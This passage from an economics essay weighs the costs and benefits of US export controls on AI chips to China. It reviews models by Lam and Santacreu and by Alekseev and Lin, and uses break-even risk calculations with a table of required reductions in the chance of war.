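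The paper has changed a good deal since then. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, controls still have no role when only consumption counts, and a government would intervene only if it also valued leadership. Lam and Santacreu add there that a split between countries lowers long-run growth, and they no longer mention retaliation or the best level of control. The abstract of the latest revision, from July 2026, does not mention export controls. In it, they emphasise that a smaller market reduces the return on frontier technologies, while higher royalties can shift innovation towards the leading country.

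The finding that the best control falls short of a ban should carry less weight than one kept through every revision, although its removal from the abstract does not mean it was wrong. The point about consumption is more reliable, and nearly true by definition, since a government that puts no value on a lead has little reason to give anything up for one. The model concerns licences for technology, whereas Nvidia sells finished chips, so the model's numbers would not apply directly to the AI chip controls.

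*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* examines when a technological leader gains from blocking a transfer of technology to another country. In its model, countries divide their resources between producing goods and arming themselves, and each may lose part of its output to the other. The leader has an incentive to block the transfer when it is far ahead, when output is insecure, and when the other country has limited capacity to absorb the latest technology. The last condition fits China poorly, because its developers have made very good use of the American chips they could get.

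All these models measure costs and benefits for one country. A relative lead is worth much less to the world, because every month the United States gains is a month China loses. If both governments value being ahead equally, the gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the fall in consumption. The world gains security only if the lead makes a war or an AI catastrophe less likely or less harmful. Controls may therefore leave the world worse off, as critics say, even when they are good policy for the United States.

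### The value of winning a conflict

Alekseev and Lin estimate that the United States values winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP, or roughly $75 trillion. They inferred this figure from American military spending in 2018, not from the chip controls, by assuming that the last dollar spent on defence was worth exactly as much as a dollar left with households.

In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out changes in wages and prices, the implied value is:

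V = S / (γ·p·(1 − p))

V is the value of winning, p is the chance of winning, and S is the value of the country's military strength, including equipment it already has. The parameter γ sets how much extra strength improves p. Alekseev and Lin estimate from military spending since 1950 that γ is about 0.5.

If the two sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5), 1% more military strength raises the chance of winning by about 0.125 percentage points. The yearly military budgets and existing equipment of the United States and its allies together equal 22.7% of American GDP, so 1% more strength costs 0.227% of GDP. If that is a fair price for the increase in the chance of winning, winning must be worth about 182% of GDP. The full model, in which military spending also changes wages and prices, raises this to 249%.

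The result depends heavily on what counts as military strength. The full model gives 36% of GDP when it counts the annual budget alone, and 179% when it adds the United States' own equipment. Alekseev and Lin chose the highest figure because the security situation has worsened since 2018, military spending has risen, and nobody knows the size of secret budgets.

Even a precise figure would describe the government's choices without showing that they were right. If Congress doubled the military budget only to protect jobs in members' districts, the method would produce a higher value for winning. The method also treats the whole American military budget as preparation for a conflict with China, because only the United States and China have armies in the model, but part of the money goes towards deterring Russia and fighting terrorism. The estimate is useful as a test of consistency. A government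 that spends this much on defence should be willing to accept some economic cost from chip controls that have a similar effect, but the cost of both may be too high.

In the model, export policy is also a weak way to gain a military advantage. The best American export taxes, applied to all kinds of goods, would improve the United States' military position relative to China's by 1.7% and raise American welfare, including the value of security, by 0.2%. If China's government could raise taxes to protect its military budget, the military improvement would be only about 0.3%, and Chinese households would bear more of the cost. Shifting resources into the American defence industry would improve the military position by 11%. However, the model leaves out innovation, which is the main reason for controlling AI chips, so it may underestimate what those controls achieve.

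### How much risk a control has to remove

A break-even calculation avoids having to estimate the benefit directly. If a control costs K a year and might prevent a loss of D, it pays for itself when it reduces the yearly probability of that loss by at least:

Δp = K / D

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a report that export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, Nvidia would lose $32 billion in sales a year, or about $23 billion in profit at its expected gross margin. Suppose, then, that a control costs $20 billion a year and might prevent a war that would cost $10 trillion. The control breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of war by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.8%.

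The table shows the required reduction, in percentage points a year, under other assumptions:

| Annual cost of the control | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| $20 billion | 2 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| $110 billion | 11 | 1.1 | 0.15 |

The lowest cost might apply during a shortage, when other customers buy nearly all the chips that China cannot. The highest is Jinji and Ozawa's estimate of the global cost of a much wider break in trade and technology between the United States and China. The $75 trillion figure comes from Alekseev and Lin. The required reduction ranges from 0.003 to 11 percentage points, so two people who agree about how the controls work can still disagree about whether they are worthwhile.

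The 25% fee would raise $13.5 billion on the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered. By the same formula, that would equal the expected harm if the chips increased the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.135 percentage points.

History can't show whether a control meets such a threshold. An event with a 1% chance each year happens about once a century, and one with a 0.8% chance about once every 125 years, so telling them apart would take thousands of years of records. Anyone who claims that the controls meet or miss the threshold is relying on judgement about how wars start and what AI can do.

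The test is harder to pass if the control only improves the chance of winning a war instead of preventing one. If the chance of war is 1% a year and losing would cost $10 trillion more than winning, a control that costs $20 billion a year has to raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The test is also harder if the costs outlast the control. At $20 billion a year, a five-year control costs $100 billion, but if rivals keep some of the market afterward and American firms lose another $10 billion a year for ten years, the total doubles, and so does the required reduction in risk.

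The test is too easy to pass when the possible loss is very large. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that costs $1,000 trillion, a $20 billion control would need to reduce the yearly risk by only 0.002 percentage points to justify its cost. A control that increased the risk by that amount, perhaps by making an AI race more reckless, would do $20 billion of expected harm on top of its cost. At this scale, the economic cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the control makes catastrophe more or less likely.

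The direction of the effect is uncertain for ordinary wars too. Alekseev and Lin take the probability of conflict as given, but trade may influence it. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that more trade between countries significantly reduces both the probability and intensity of conflict. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) argues that a country that depends less on China needs to make fewer concessions to keep the peace, but that both sides then have less reason for restraint, which can raise the risk of escalation.

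Both studies concern trade in general, and AI chips are a small part of trade between the United States and China, so a chip control probably has a much smaller effect. But the reduction in risk needed to justify the control is also small. If weaker trade ties raised the yearly chance of war by 0.1 percentage points, the $20 billion control in the main example would have to lower it by 0.3 points in other ways to break even.
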